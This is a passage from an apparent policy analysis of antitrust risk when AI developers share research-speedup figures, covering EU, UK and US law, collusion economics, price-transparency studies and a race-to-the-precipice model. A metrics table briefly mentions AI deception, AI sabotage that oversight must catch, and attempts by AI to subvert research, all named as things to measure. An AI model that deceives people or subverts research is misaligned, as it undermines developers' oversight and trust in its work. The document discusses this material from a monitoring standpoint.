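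Information that competitors and customers can all obtain easily is usually not sensitive. But companies can still break the rules by privately exchanging a more detailed or more frequent version of it. Disclosing information publicly does not always protect a company, because a public statement can be a signal to rivals. In one of the Commission's examples, a chief executive tells investors that the industry needs a price rise and that she would go along with any increase her competitors announced. If they respond as she hopes, the Commission may treat her statement as part of a concerted practice.

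The Commission also considers harm to companies left out of the exchange, an issue largely absent from the main US cases. If the largest developers shared strategically valuable figures but excluded a smaller developer, it could find it harder to compete. Opening the exchange to any developer on fair terms would reduce this danger.

Companies with a good reason to share data can use a trustee, an independent third party that collects, checks and combines the figures. Each company should see only its own data and the combined result. Government support for the exchange is not a complete defence. If a government encourages developers to share figures but lets them choose which ones, Article 101 still applies to their choices.

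### What the guidelines state about research plans

The Commission's guidelines count harm to innovation as harm to competition, alongside higher prices and lower output. This follows from Article 101, which names agreements that limit or control "technical development, or investment". The guidelines discuss research in several places, but they do not list research and development plans as a separate type of sensitive information.

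The guidelines list types of information whose exchange has counted as a restriction by object. These include current and future commercial strategy, and future product characteristics that matter to consumers, which was added based on a case about carmakers' emissions technology. A developer's plan to release a model with certain abilities would fit the product characteristics category much better than a bare statement that its research has become faster.

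Another passage describes competitors who meet to lobby over environmental rules. They are allowed to share historical information about the products they already sell. If they go on to discuss products in development, they could reach an understanding that none of them will do better than the law requires, which would be a restriction by object. AI developers who meet to discuss regulation could make the same mistake if they moved from discussing past safety results to discussing what each is building next.

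The guidelines also warn that, in a market with few competitors and high barriers to entry, companies that continuously publish their research costs with no apparent benefit to consumers may be doing so to run or monitor a collusive arrangement. Regularly publishing speedup figures could raise the same suspicion. Developers could reasonably answer that governments and researchers have asked for the figures, but that answer is weaker for details that only a competitor could use.

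### Where the UK differs

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the UK rules. UK courts normally follow EU judgments from before 2021, including *John Deere*, *Asnef-Equifax* and *T-Mobile*, but *Banco BPN* does not bind them. The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) is very close to the EU guidelines, with a few differences that matter for speedup figures.

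| Issue | European Commission | CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies with 80% of a stable market exchange individual cost data | May be a restriction by object | In principle not a restriction by object if they cannot work out each other's current prices, but likely to restrict competition by effect |
| Companies in a concentrated market keep publishing research costs, with no apparent benefit to consumers | May indicate collusion | May indicate collusion if there is no other plausible explanation |
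| Frequent disruptive innovation | Not among the listed signs of an unstable market | May make the market too unstable for companies to coordinate |
| Showing that an exchange is indispensable | It must be the least restrictive way to achieve the benefit | It must be reasonably necessary to achieve the benefit |

The point about disruptive innovation helps developers most, because new models can change their relative positions within months. But the CMA adds that companies in an unstable market may need to exchange information more often to coordinate. The argument could therefore support an annual pool more than a monthly one.

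The CMA is at least as strict as the Commission about vague statements. It cites *Lexon v CMA* (2021), a case about companies that exchanged information to slow a fall in the price of a medicine. One company reassured a competitor that its "strategy hasn't changed at all". The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal found that this statement, which contained no figures, was an infringement by object in the circumstances.

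Linklaters' *New guidance in the UK for horizontal agreements… but pitfalls remain* warned that the category of "non-private" information proposed in the CMA's draft guidance would cause confusion and differences from EU law. The final version instead uses the term "genuinely public" for information that outsiders can obtain as cheaply as the companies exchanging it. A rival can still reduce uncertainty by privately confirming a published fact and adding its own opinion.

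### A forecast at a forum meeting

Suppose a research director at developer A tells rivals B and C, at an industry forum meeting, that AI will double A's research output next year. A has not published this forecast. B and C listen but offer no forecasts of their own.

In the EU, an authority could argue that B and C accepted the information and that all three companies took part in a concerted practice. It could then presume that B and C used the forecast when planning their own work. A would also be at risk, even though it learned nothing. B would be in a much stronger position if it had objected and left the room.

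It is less clear that the forecast restricts competition by object. The *T-Mobile* test concerns changes in what a company does on the market, and B and C still do not know what A will release, when or at what price. The authority would probably have to examine the forecast's effects, although potential effects would be enough. The small number of frontier developers would count against A. If the director had added that A would now release its next model in March instead of September, the case for a restriction by object would be much stronger.

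A might reply that it shared the forecast for safety reasons. To win an exemption, it would have to explain why it needed to tell its rivals rather than a government or a trustee. Its position would be better if the forecast were already public. For example, repeating OpenAI's published March 2028 target at a meeting would tell rivals little new. The UK analysis would be similar, though the CMA might give more weight to the speed of innovation. A still could not rely on the forecast being vague.

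In the United States, a plaintiff would first have to prove an agreement. An unprompted remark is not an agreement, so the plaintiff would need more, such as evidence that A expected forecasts in return, as the box makers in *Container* expected prices. The plaintiff would then have to show harm under the rule of reason, and could not rely on the EU presumption that B and C used what they heard. The claim would probably fail unless the three companies went on to exchange forecasts regularly or agreed to delay their models.

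EU law is stricter here mainly because it puts more of the burden of proof on the companies. B and C may have to prove that they ignored a forecast they never asked for, whereas a US plaintiff has to prove that they joined an agreement and that it harmed competition. A developer that sells in both places has good reason to run its meetings by the European rules, with a fixed agenda, accurate minutes, a competition lawyer in the room and no private forecasts.

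## How can shared research figures help rivals collude?

Competing companies could usually earn more in total by acting like a single monopolist, charging higher prices or spending less on improving their products. Apart from the law, the main obstacle is that each company could earn even more by secretly cheating while the others cooperate. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated this as a problem of information. Any agreement that is profitable to break needs enforcement, and companies can't enforce it if they don't know who is breaking it.

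### What collusion requires

Colluding companies need a shared target, so that each knows what the others expect of it. They also need to detect cheating and punish it severely enough to make it unprofitable. Shared data can provide the target and reveal cheating, and the companies can punish it by going back to full competition.

Stigler mostly discussed secret price cuts. A company that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, but every company loses some customers anyway, so a rival can't be sure why its customers left. Pooling records makes cheating easier to detect. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers serve 100 buyers, and each buyer has a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller. A cheater could raise its sales by about 50% before any one rival had good reason to suspect it, but only by about 29% if the other nine combined their records. Stigler added that a pool can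 mislead its members, because one of them may be the cheater.

If colluding companies detect cheating slowly, they have to keep prices only a little above the competitive level so that nobody is strongly tempted to cheat. Stigler also predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who reveal the prices they are offered, such as a government that opens sealed bids in public. The government does this to keep the process honest, but opening them publicly also lets every bidder check whether the others kept to an agreed price.

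### What AI developers could collude about

In AI research, collusion would mean developers agreeing to slow their research or spend less on it. Frontier developers spend heavily on chips and researchers partly because their rivals do. If they all cut their research budgets by a fifth, they might keep roughly the same market positions, save a great deal of money and sell their existing models for longer, while customers waited longer for better models. But a developer that secretly kept its budget unchanged could release a stronger model and take customers from the rest.

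The others would eventually notice the stronger model, but by then the cheater would have profited. Speedup figures could expose the cheating earlier. If every developer has reported for a year that AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast, and one suddenly reports 2.5, the others may suspect that it has put far more computing power into automating its research.

A developer's speedup figure is a rough guide to its effort. The speedup might rise because a new model happened to be good at research, with no extra effort by the company. A developer could also race ahead by buying more chips while its speedup stayed the same. Rivals would learn more by combining the figure with spending or hiring data.

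Stigler doubted that research was a promising subject for collusion. Companies need a clear policy to agree on, and he gave "directions of research" as an example of a choice too vague for that. A common standard for measuring speedup would make collusion somewhat easier, because rivals could set a numerical target and compare their results.

### How late can the data be?

A simple repeated game shows why the age of the data matters. Each developer earns 10 per quarter if all hold back. A developer that cheats earns 16 per quarter until the others find out. From then on everyone races, and each earns 6 per quarter.

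Developers value later profits less than immediate ones. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next quarter. If δ is 0.8, a profit of 10 is worth 8 today if it arrives next quarter and 6.4 if it arrives the quarter after.

Holding back forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10 / (1 − δ). If the others detect cheating after *k* quarters, the cheater earns 16 for *k* quarters and 6 in every quarter after that. This is worth (16(1 − δᵏ) + 6δᵏ) / (1 − δ). Holding back is stable if it is worth at least as much as cheating:

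10 ≥ 16(1 − δᵏ) + 6δᵏ

The right-hand side simplifies to 16 − 10δᵏ, so the condition is δᵏ ≥ 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.8, holding back is always worth 50, and the value of cheating depends on the delay.

| Quarters before detection | δᵏ | Value of cheating | Value of holding back | Is holding back stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 40.0 | 50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 48.0 | 50 | Yes |
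| 3 | 0.51 | 54.4 | 50 | No |
| 4 | 0.41 | 59.5 | 50 | No |

Rivals can sustain collusion with data shared two quarters late, but not a year late. The 45-day delay in the Agri Stats settlement would therefore be much too short to prevent collusion.

The cut-off depends heavily on how patient the developers are. If the discount factor is 0.95 per quarter, δᵏ stays above 0.6 for nine quarters, so even two-year-old data could support collusion. The factor reflects both interest rates and the chance that the arrangement ends, for example because a newcomer makes a breakthrough. That chance can explain a factor of 0.8 per quarter, which would be very low for interest rates alone. If interest alone would give a factor of 0.98 and the chance of such an upset is 18% per quarter, the combined factor is about 0.8.

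### What the example assumes

The developers in this game are equally strong, know one another's profits and face no new competitors. They always detect cheating after *k* quarters, and they punish it forever. None of these assumptions is quite true of real companies. The game also shows only that collusion could last once it began. Racing is also stable if every developer expects the others to race, so the developers would still need some way to start holding back together.

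The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a cheater loses its advantage once the others respond. If its head start were permanent, it might earn 11 per quarter after detection instead of 6. It would then earn more in every quarter than the 10 it gets by holding back, and no amount of monitoring would make holding back worthwhile. If early leads compound, as some frontier developers expect, collusion over research is harder to sustain than the table suggests.

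### How an average blurs detection

Pooled reporting would show developers an average instead of one another's figures. If four developers each have a speedup of 1.5 and one jumps to 2.5, the average rises only to 1.75. The three that held back can't easily tell whether one company sped up a lot or several got slightly better tools.

This uncertainty makes collusion harder but does not rule it out, as Green and Porter (1984) showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The companies in their model can't see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a company overproduces or if demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time before colluding again.

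In Green and Porter's model, no company ever cheats. The companies know that a low price must be due to weak demand, but they still punish it with a period of competition, because cheating would otherwise be profitable. In their example, a trade association sends its members weekly prices, and collusion lasts 40 weeks on average before a low price sets off ten weeks of competition. Those durations are close to estimates for American railways in the 1880s.

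Developers could use an average speedup as a trigger in the same way. They wouldn't need to know who had cheated, since the punishment is for everyone to race. But a vaguer signal produces more mistakes, which make collusion less valuable. In the repeated game, suppose the developers see new figures every quarter and a false alarm occurs 10% of the time when everyone is holding back. With a discount factor of 0.8 and permanent punishment, collusion is now worth 44.3 instead of 50, because a false alarm will eventually end it.

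If company-level figures expose a cheater 90% of the time, cheating for one quarter is worth 41.1, and collusion continues. If an average exposes the cheater only 40% of the time, cheating is worth 46.9, and collusion breaks down. The dividing line is a detection rate of about 63%. Averaging therefore helps only if it brings detection below that rate, which depends on how many developers contribute and how much their figures normally vary.

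Frequent reports can undo some of the blurring. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player should lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 could be bad luck, but losing 400 in 1,000 almost certainly means the die is unfair. Similarly, a year of high monthly averages would be hard to dismiss, even though a single one proves little.

Green and Porter's model applies to a stable industry in which companies choose only how much to produce, and everything is public except each company's own output. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions, although its developers do have only noisy signals of one another's effort. Green and Porter also thought that companies would probably need an explicit agreement to run such a complicated scheme. Developers who wanted to use an average this way would probably have to discuss it, which would expose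 them to a cartel case.

### What happened when governments published prices

Studies of price transparency offer the closest real evidence, although they don't cover research. Denmark's competition authority thought buyers of concrete were paying too much because sellers kept their discounts secret. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 production sites in three regions. It published each company's prices roughly every quarter, with a delay of about three months.

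Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* that average prices of the published grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. Around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, prices at four plants rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994. Those plants had previously charged up to 30% above or below their average. By the end of the study, their prices were within about 2–4% of it, and the biggest discounts had disappeared.

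Albaek and colleagues considered whether a building boom could explain the increase. Concrete production grew by nearly 20% in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level, and plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages were flat, and cement became cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because the authority refused to release its earlier data and the researchers had no prices from regions where it published nothing. The timing and the convergence of prices still make coordination the most likely explanation. The authority officially ended publication in December 1996.

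The Danish authority also gave the companies reliable price data, which they might have struggled to collect themselves. Albaek and colleagues point out that a seller that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association. Official invoice data were much harder to fake. An audited speedup pool could likewise unintentionally help rivals collude by giving them figures they can trust.

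A study of petrol stations in Chile has a stronger design. In 2012 the government made stations post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. It introduced the rule area by area between March and July, so Luco (2019), *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure*, could compare stations already on the website with stations that had not yet joined. Profit margins rose by 9% on average. The result held when Luco left out any one of the six cities in the data, though the comparison period was short because the whole country had joined within five months.

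The effect varied widely with local income, with margins rising by about 12% in the poorest areas and falling by 4% in the richest. Luco also had data from a phone app that drivers used to look up prices. The website mainly helped stations watch one another where drivers searched little, while stations had more reason to compete where drivers searched a lot. The evidence on searching is only a correlation, because high prices may cause people to search.

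Price transparency lowered supermarket prices in Israel. From May 2015, chains had to post the price of every item in their stores online. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) compares prices before and after the change. An earlier version of the study estimated that prices fell 4–5% relative to four comparison groups: the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already public; products in the same stores whose prices a consumer organisation had long published; and similar products in drugstores and in small groceries, both of which were exempt from the rule. The results were consistent across all four groups, so a general fall in food costs is an unlikely explanation.

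Few Israeli shoppers used the price comparison websites, but newspapers and broadcasters used the data to run large price surveys, and discount chains quoted the results in their advertisements. Shoppers learned which chains were cheap without searching, and the expensive chains had to respond. Coordination was probably also harder in supermarkets, because each chain sells thousands of products, while a petrol station or concrete plant has only a few prices for its rivals to watch.

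The outcome in the three cases seems to have depended mostly on whether buyers or sellers made better use of the information. In that respect, company-level speedup figures look more like Danish concrete prices than Israeli grocery prices. A business choosing an AI model can compare prices and try the models itself, so it gains little from knowing how fast a developer's research is going, and a rival gains much more. But AI models differ from one another and change often, so developers would find it harder to coordinate than concrete plants did. The price studies give good reason for caution about publishing company-level figures, but they don't show how large the effect on research would be.

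Restricting information can also weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement cut off one company's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Margins rose because the company could no longer react quickly to its rivals, which in effect committed it to its own prices. Removing one developer from an exchange while the others continue might therefore not restore competition.

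### How the same figures could intensify a race

Shared figures could also make developers compete too hard and cut safety work to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this danger as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

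The result also depends on the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to one another. The model assumes every team has the same enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second, so public information is most dangerous when it reveals a close race. With an enmity of 1, the second team is willing to drop all precautions to win. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 can then keep a safety level of only 0.3 and still win, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

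The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (0.5), capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Developers already know much about their own capability, so sharing speedup figures would move them from the middle column towards the last one. That raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it in the second setting. Armstrong and colleagues emphasise the danger of too much information, but they also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

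The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model assumes one race, one winner and perfectly accurate information. A speedup figure measures how fast a company's research is going rather than how much progress it has made, so a developer with a high speedup may still be well behind.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) applied a related model to states developing a dangerous military technology. They found that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and have more reason to race when they discover they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

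### When each effect should dominate

Whether sharing figures leads rivals to collude or to race depends mainly on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can copy an advance within months, a firm that breaks a shared slowdown gains little before the others retaliate, so the slowdown can be stable. If a lead keeps growing, retaliation comes too late to deter cheating, and a firm that learns a rival is close has a reason to speed up.

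The companies' time horizon matters for the same reason. *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues, models how colluding companies share information and examines 31 years of monthly production forecasts by US carmakers. In its model, colluding companies are more likely to share when demand is low and they are planning far ahead. AI developers may have a much shorter horizon. A company that expects automated research to decide the contest by 2028, OpenAI's target date, has little reason to protect a collusive arrangement for the 2030s.

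Delaying and averaging the pooled figures can do a lot to prevent collusion, because colluding developers need figures recent and precise enough to expose cheating. But a race can start with much less information. A developer that sees an industry average of 2 when its own speedup is 1.4 may decide to work faster, even if the average is a year old and it doesn't know which rival is ahead.

For now, frontier developers seem more likely to respond to shared figures by racing than by colluding, because they expect large rewards for being first and their relative positions can change quickly. Collusion would become more plausible if progress slowed, research became more expensive and the same few companies stayed on top. A pool of shared figures that was harmless at first could then help them collude. Luco cites research on petrol stations in Perth, Australia, which had to report the next day's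 prices to the authorities and took twelve years to learn how to use the system to coordinate.

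## Which speedup figures are competitively sensitive?

Chan and colleagues rated the sensitivity of each of their fourteen metrics by how much its disclosure could hurt the company. Under antitrust law, sensitivity depends instead on how much competition would suffer if rivals had the figure. The two assessments often match, but some figures that embarrass a company pose no antitrust problem, and companies would gladly exchange some figures that could harm competition.

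### The fourteen metrics

| Metric | Rating | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Low | Companies already publish good results |
| AI compared with people, and with people using AI | Low to moderate | Results could undermine marketing or alarm the public |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Details could help attackers |
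| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Low to moderate | Bad scores could damage a product's reputation |
| Compute efficiency | Low to moderate | Companies that lag may want to hide it |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | Answers are subjective and tell rivals little |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Reveals strategy and internal decision-making |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Shows what AI has automated; staff may want privacy |
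| Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | Could reveal poor oversight |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | Could reduce trust in products and expose weaknesses |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Pay could cause embarrassment; goals reveal strategy |
| Compute split | High | Reveals resources and research productivity |
| Capital share | Moderate | Reveals how a company spends, but no techniques |
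| Lists of what AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Could expose security practices |

Several of these ratings have little to do with competition between developers. A count of subversion attempts could frighten customers, but a competitor could learn almost nothing from it about prices or release dates. Exchanging it would probably raise few antitrust concerns.

Chan and colleagues worry that publishing salaries would attract criticism and cause friction among staff. The antitrust concern is that employers could use the figures to hold pay down. Employers might be happy to exchange pay data for that reason, so a company's willingness to share a figure with rivals is poor evidence that sharing it is safe.

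The ratings also apply to whole metrics, while the legal tests depend on details such as a figure's age. Staff surveys have a low rating, but one suggested question is how much AI tools will speed up progress over the next six months, and the answers would be forecasts. Subjectivity does not make a survey safe either, because the European Commission considers that even incorrect information can influence competitors.

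### Which markets could suffer

An exchange of information can be harmless in one market and harmful in another. Sharing speedup figures could affect at least four markets: the sale of AI models, innovation, the hiring of researchers and the purchase of computing power.

In model sales, sharing speedup figures could lead to higher prices or worse service. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes model development as highly oligopolistic but contested. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight, and a developer typically keeps such a position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers could cite that fall in their defence, but a plaintiff could reply that prices would have fallen even faster if developers had not shared the figures.

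Companies compete in innovation before a product is on sale. Speedup figures affect this kind of competition most directly because they concern the research itself. If sharing them weakened that competition, the harm would be better models arriving later or not at all.

Developers also compete for employees, sometimes with companies that sell different products. The *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published in January 2025, give the example of aircraft makers and their parts suppliers, who may hire the same engineers. A chip designer that joined AI developers in sharing speedup figures could similarly compete with them for researchers, even if it never sold an AI model.

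Finally, developers compete to buy chips and rent data centres. If they knew each other's planned purchases, they could avoid bidding against each other. But they would struggle to force prices down because the sellers are powerful. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in 2023, and three companies had 74% of cloud computing. A more realistic problem is that some suppliers are also rivals. Google, for example, rents out computing power and develops its own models.

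In each of the following five cases, developer A privately sends a figure to rivals B and C, and they send theirs in return. These facts establish an agreement to exchange information, so the remaining question is how harmful the information is.

### Last year's average staff-reported speedup

Suppose developer A's researchers reported that AI made their work twice as fast last year, on average. Its rival B would learn little about A's next release, because staff estimates are unreliable and speeding up tasks does not speed up overall progress by the same amount. B would learn almost nothing about A's costs, and only a little about whether A might need fewer new researchers. If B's own staff reported only a 1.3x speedup, B might give them better tools, which would increase competition.

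A US plaintiff would struggle to show harm from such a rough, old figure. The European Commission would probably not be very concerned either, as long as the figure really was old. A result for 2026 that A sends in January 2027 is last year's figure but may be only weeks old.

More detailed figures would increase the risk. If the staff who train A's models reported a speedup of 3 and its safety staff reported 1.2, B would know where A's tools work best.

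### Current capital share

B can use A's capital share, the fraction of A's research spending that goes to computing, to estimate how much A spends on computing. If *s* is the capital share and *N* is everything else A spends on research, computing costs are *N* × *s* / (1 − *s*). B can estimate *N* from A's headcount, which outsiders can partly reconstruct from LinkedIn. If A has 2,000 researchers and spends about $1 million a year on each, including pay and other costs, *N* is about $2 billion a year. A capital share of 80% then implies about $8 billion a year in computing costs.

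If the share rises by five percentage points to 85%, the same formula gives $11.3 billion, which means A is spending 42% more on computing. B can calculate the 42% without knowing *N*, provided *N* has stayed the same. B could reasonably conclude that A is training a larger model, running many more agents or paying more for chips.

In the United States, the figure would raise concerns because it is current, specific to one company and related to costs. But research spending is mostly a fixed cost, so it affects the price of using a model less directly than the cost of serving each customer does. A court would have to weigh the effects of sharing it under the rule of reason.

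The European Commission gives an example of three companies exchanging data on variable costs in a stable market. Exchanging capital share figures fits that example poorly, because research costs are mostly fixed and the AI market changes quickly. An authority would therefore be more likely to examine the exchange's effects than to treat it as a restriction by object.

### The planned compute split for the next training run

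Suppose A tells B and C that from February to April it will move 40% of its computing power from serving customers to training a new model. B and C now know that A will have less capacity to sell for three months, so they can keep their prices up with less fear of losing customers to A. They can also guess that A will release a new model a few months after April, and can time their own releases around it.

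The plan would probably be reliable, too. Chan and colleagues point out that the main stage of training needs months of planning and dedicated hardware, so A could not easily change the plan. They also note that in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much computing this stage uses, which suggests that these developers consider even past totals valuable.

US courts have not ruled on rivals sharing a compute plan, but this plan reveals future output and strategy, which are among the riskiest subjects to share under the rule of reason. If all three developers then cut capacity or delayed their models, the exchange could also be used as evidence of an agreement to limit output.

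The EU risk is higher still. The European Commission's list of information exchanges that have been treated as restrictions by object includes exchanges about future production capacity as well as future strategy. Computing power for training is not production capacity in the usual sense, but A's split also shows how much computing power is left for customers. An authority would have a good argument that the exchange removed uncertainty about the timing and extent of A's next move.

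### Researcher headcount and pay

Total headcount is fairly safe to share, because much of that information is already public. It is also an ambiguous sign of automation, since a developer may keep hiring while some essential work still needs people. A breakdown by team reveals more. If A moved 60 researchers from language models to robotics, B could learn from the breakdown about a product that A had not announced.

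Pay figures are much riskier to share. Suppose A, B and C each pay senior researchers about $1 million a year, and A is considering offering $1.3 million to attract researchers from B. If A learns that neither rival pays more than $1 million, it may offer $1.05 million instead. Each researcher it hires would then earn $250,000 a year less, even though the companies never agreed on salaries.

The DOJ and FTC say that exchanging sensitive pay information can be unlawful if it is likely to harm competition, whether or not the employers intended harm. Using a third party or an algorithm does not remove the risk, nor does a legitimate joint project, so working together on safety would not by itself justify developers exchanging salaries. An exchange may also be evidence of an agreement to fix wages, which the DOJ can prosecute as a crime.

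The agencies cite two settlements. In 1994, a society of hospital personnel managers in Utah settled claims that it had kept nurses' pay artificially low by exchanging current and planned wages. In 2023, poultry processors and a data consultancy settled similar claims about workers at processing plants. The legal theory is the same for researchers at AI companies, although they earn far more.

The guidelines have no legal force and may not last. The law firm Clifford Chance's *The gig is up* (2025) noted that the FTC approved them 3–2 along party lines, and that Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, was about to become its chair. But withdrawing the guidelines would not remove much of the risk, because they rest on older cases, and *Todd v. Exxon* would still apply to salary exchanges.

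The European Commission treats coordinating purchase prices as possible cartel conduct. Pay is the price of labour, so exchanging planned salary offers could be a restriction by object.

Industry surveys often include salaries and benefits, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, so developers might add them to a speedup pool out of habit. They would gain little, because a pool could measure automation well without them. Chan and colleagues suggest salaries only as one possible sign of whether AI is widening the gap between the best researchers and the rest.

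### A forecast date for full automation

Suppose A privately tells B and C that it expects AI to do all its research by June 2027. They may infer that A expects a much stronger model before then, that it will soon need fewer junior researchers, and that it has ordered the chips to run many agents. Each inference is uncertain, since A may be too optimistic. But B might still hurry its own research or try to buy chips before A does.

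The legal analysis is similar to that of the earlier example of a forecast at a forum meeting, but this time B and C send forecasts in return. A US plaintiff could therefore prove an agreement more easily, but would still struggle to show harm. In the closest EU precedents, sharing forecasts of demand and sales has counted as a restriction by object. A technical forecast doesn't predict demand or sales, but the risk would rise if A tied the date to a product release or a hiring freeze.

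Publishing the date would reduce the risk, provided A did not make its plans depend on what its competitors do. The European Commission advises against such conditions, so "We expect to automate our research by June 2027" is much safer than "we will automate our research by June 2027 unless our competitors agree to wait".

### From safest to riskiest

The ranking below assumes that a few frontier developers privately exchange company-level figures. It separates headcount from pay because the risks are so different.

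| Rank | Figure | Why it ranks here | Markets most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | Last year's average staff-reported speedup | Old, rough and hard to act on | Innovation |
| 2 | Total researcher headcount | Partly public already | Hiring |
| 3 | Current capital share | Reveals current spending on computing | Innovation, purchase of compute |
| 4 | Unpublished forecast date for full automation | Concerns future strategy, but is uncertain | Innovation, hiring |
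| 5 | Planned compute split | Reveals specific and reliable plans | Model sales, innovation |
| 6 (riskiest) | Current or planned pay | Has clear precedents, and victims can calculate their losses | Hiring |

Chan and colleagues rate the compute split as more sensitive than pay. That is probably right commercially, since knowing the split could help a rival much more. Pay carries the greater legal risk, because researchers could rely on existing cases and compare their salaries before and after the exchange, while customers harmed by an exchange of compute plans would lack such a simple comparison. The difference in legal risk is smaller in the EU, where an authority might not need to prove anticompetitive effects for either exchange.

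Some people want formal protection for the safe end of the ranking. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that exchanges should be presumptively lawful if the information is non-strategic, sufficiently historical and appropriately aggregated. Last year's staff survey could meet that test once a collector had combined several developers' results, but US law currently has no such presumption.

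### When a harmless ratio reveals a breakthrough

Capital share ranks in the middle, but it could occasionally reveal one of A's most valuable secrets. Suppose A spends $8 billion a year on computing for research, $6 billion of it on training runs, and another $2 billion on all other research costs. Its researchers then find a way to train equally good models with half the computing. A's computing costs fall to $5 billion, and its capital share falls from 80% to 71%.

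B has estimated A's other costs at $2 billion, so it can calculate from the new figure that A has cut its computing costs by $3 billion. Without that estimate, the figure would suggest only that A has become slightly less automated. A might have cancelled a training run or found cheaper chips, but if it soon releases a better model, a breakthrough in training becomes a much more likely explanation. B still doesn't know the method, but knowing that one exists may justify looking for it. B can also expect that A can afford to lower its prices.

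A might instead spend the saved $3 billion on more experiments. Its capital share would then stay at 80%, but training would fall from 75% of research computing to about 38%, so the change would be visible in its compute split.

A ranking by type of figure therefore works for ordinary results but can fail when a figure changes suddenly. A could not solve the problem by withholding an unusual result, since the missing figure would alert its rivals. It would be safer to set the rules in advance, for example by delaying every figure by the same amount or publishing only ranges, which the European Commission recommends where possible. A range of 65–85% would hide A's breakthrough, but it would also hide a rise from 66% to 84%, the kind of change that officials tracking automation would most want to see.

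## What if the rivals are also discussing the pace of research?

Results from an old staff survey are about the safest data that rival developers could exchange, but sharing them becomes riskier if the same companies are also discussing how fast AI research should go. A plaintiff could then argue that the companies share the figures to check who is keeping to a slowdown. In 2026, several frontier developers began talking publicly about a slowdown, and four of their subscribers have already sued.

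### How a slowdown changes the risk

Suppose developers A, B and C send each other monthly figures on how much AI speeds up their research. If they do nothing more, a court would judge the exchange under the rule of reason. If they also agree not to let AI more than double their research speed, a plaintiff can challenge that agreement instead, and the per se rule normally applies to agreements to restrict output.

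The figures would let the developers enforce the limit, because A and C could see when B had broken it and speed up in response. Exchanging them would also help prove that the limit exists. Companies that say they want a slowdown and also regularly exchange the figures they would need to police one look more like conspirators than companies that do only one of these things. It would help the developers if the exchange began before the talks, but they could still have started using it later to police the limit.

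A court might hesitate to apply the per se rule, because an agreement to slow research is a less familiar restraint than an agreement to cut lumber production. The closest precedents involve carmakers that were accused of holding back technology or admitted doing so.

### Three cases against carmakers

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and its largest members, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce air pollution from cars. They had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on these devices free of charge, so none of them could gain much by inventing a better one. According to the government, they also agreed in early 1964 to try to put off exhaust controls on new cars in California until the 1967 model year. That summer California approved four devices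 from outside suppliers, which made controls mandatory on 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced that they could have their own devices ready for that model year.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay the devices or to restrict publicity about research on them. It also required them to license the shared patents to others without royalties. The decree barred agreements to exchange unpublished information about applied research, but the companies could still share basic research into what car emissions contain and what harm they do. A similar line for AI would let developers share findings about why models deceive people, but probably not unpublished figures on how well their agents speed up research.

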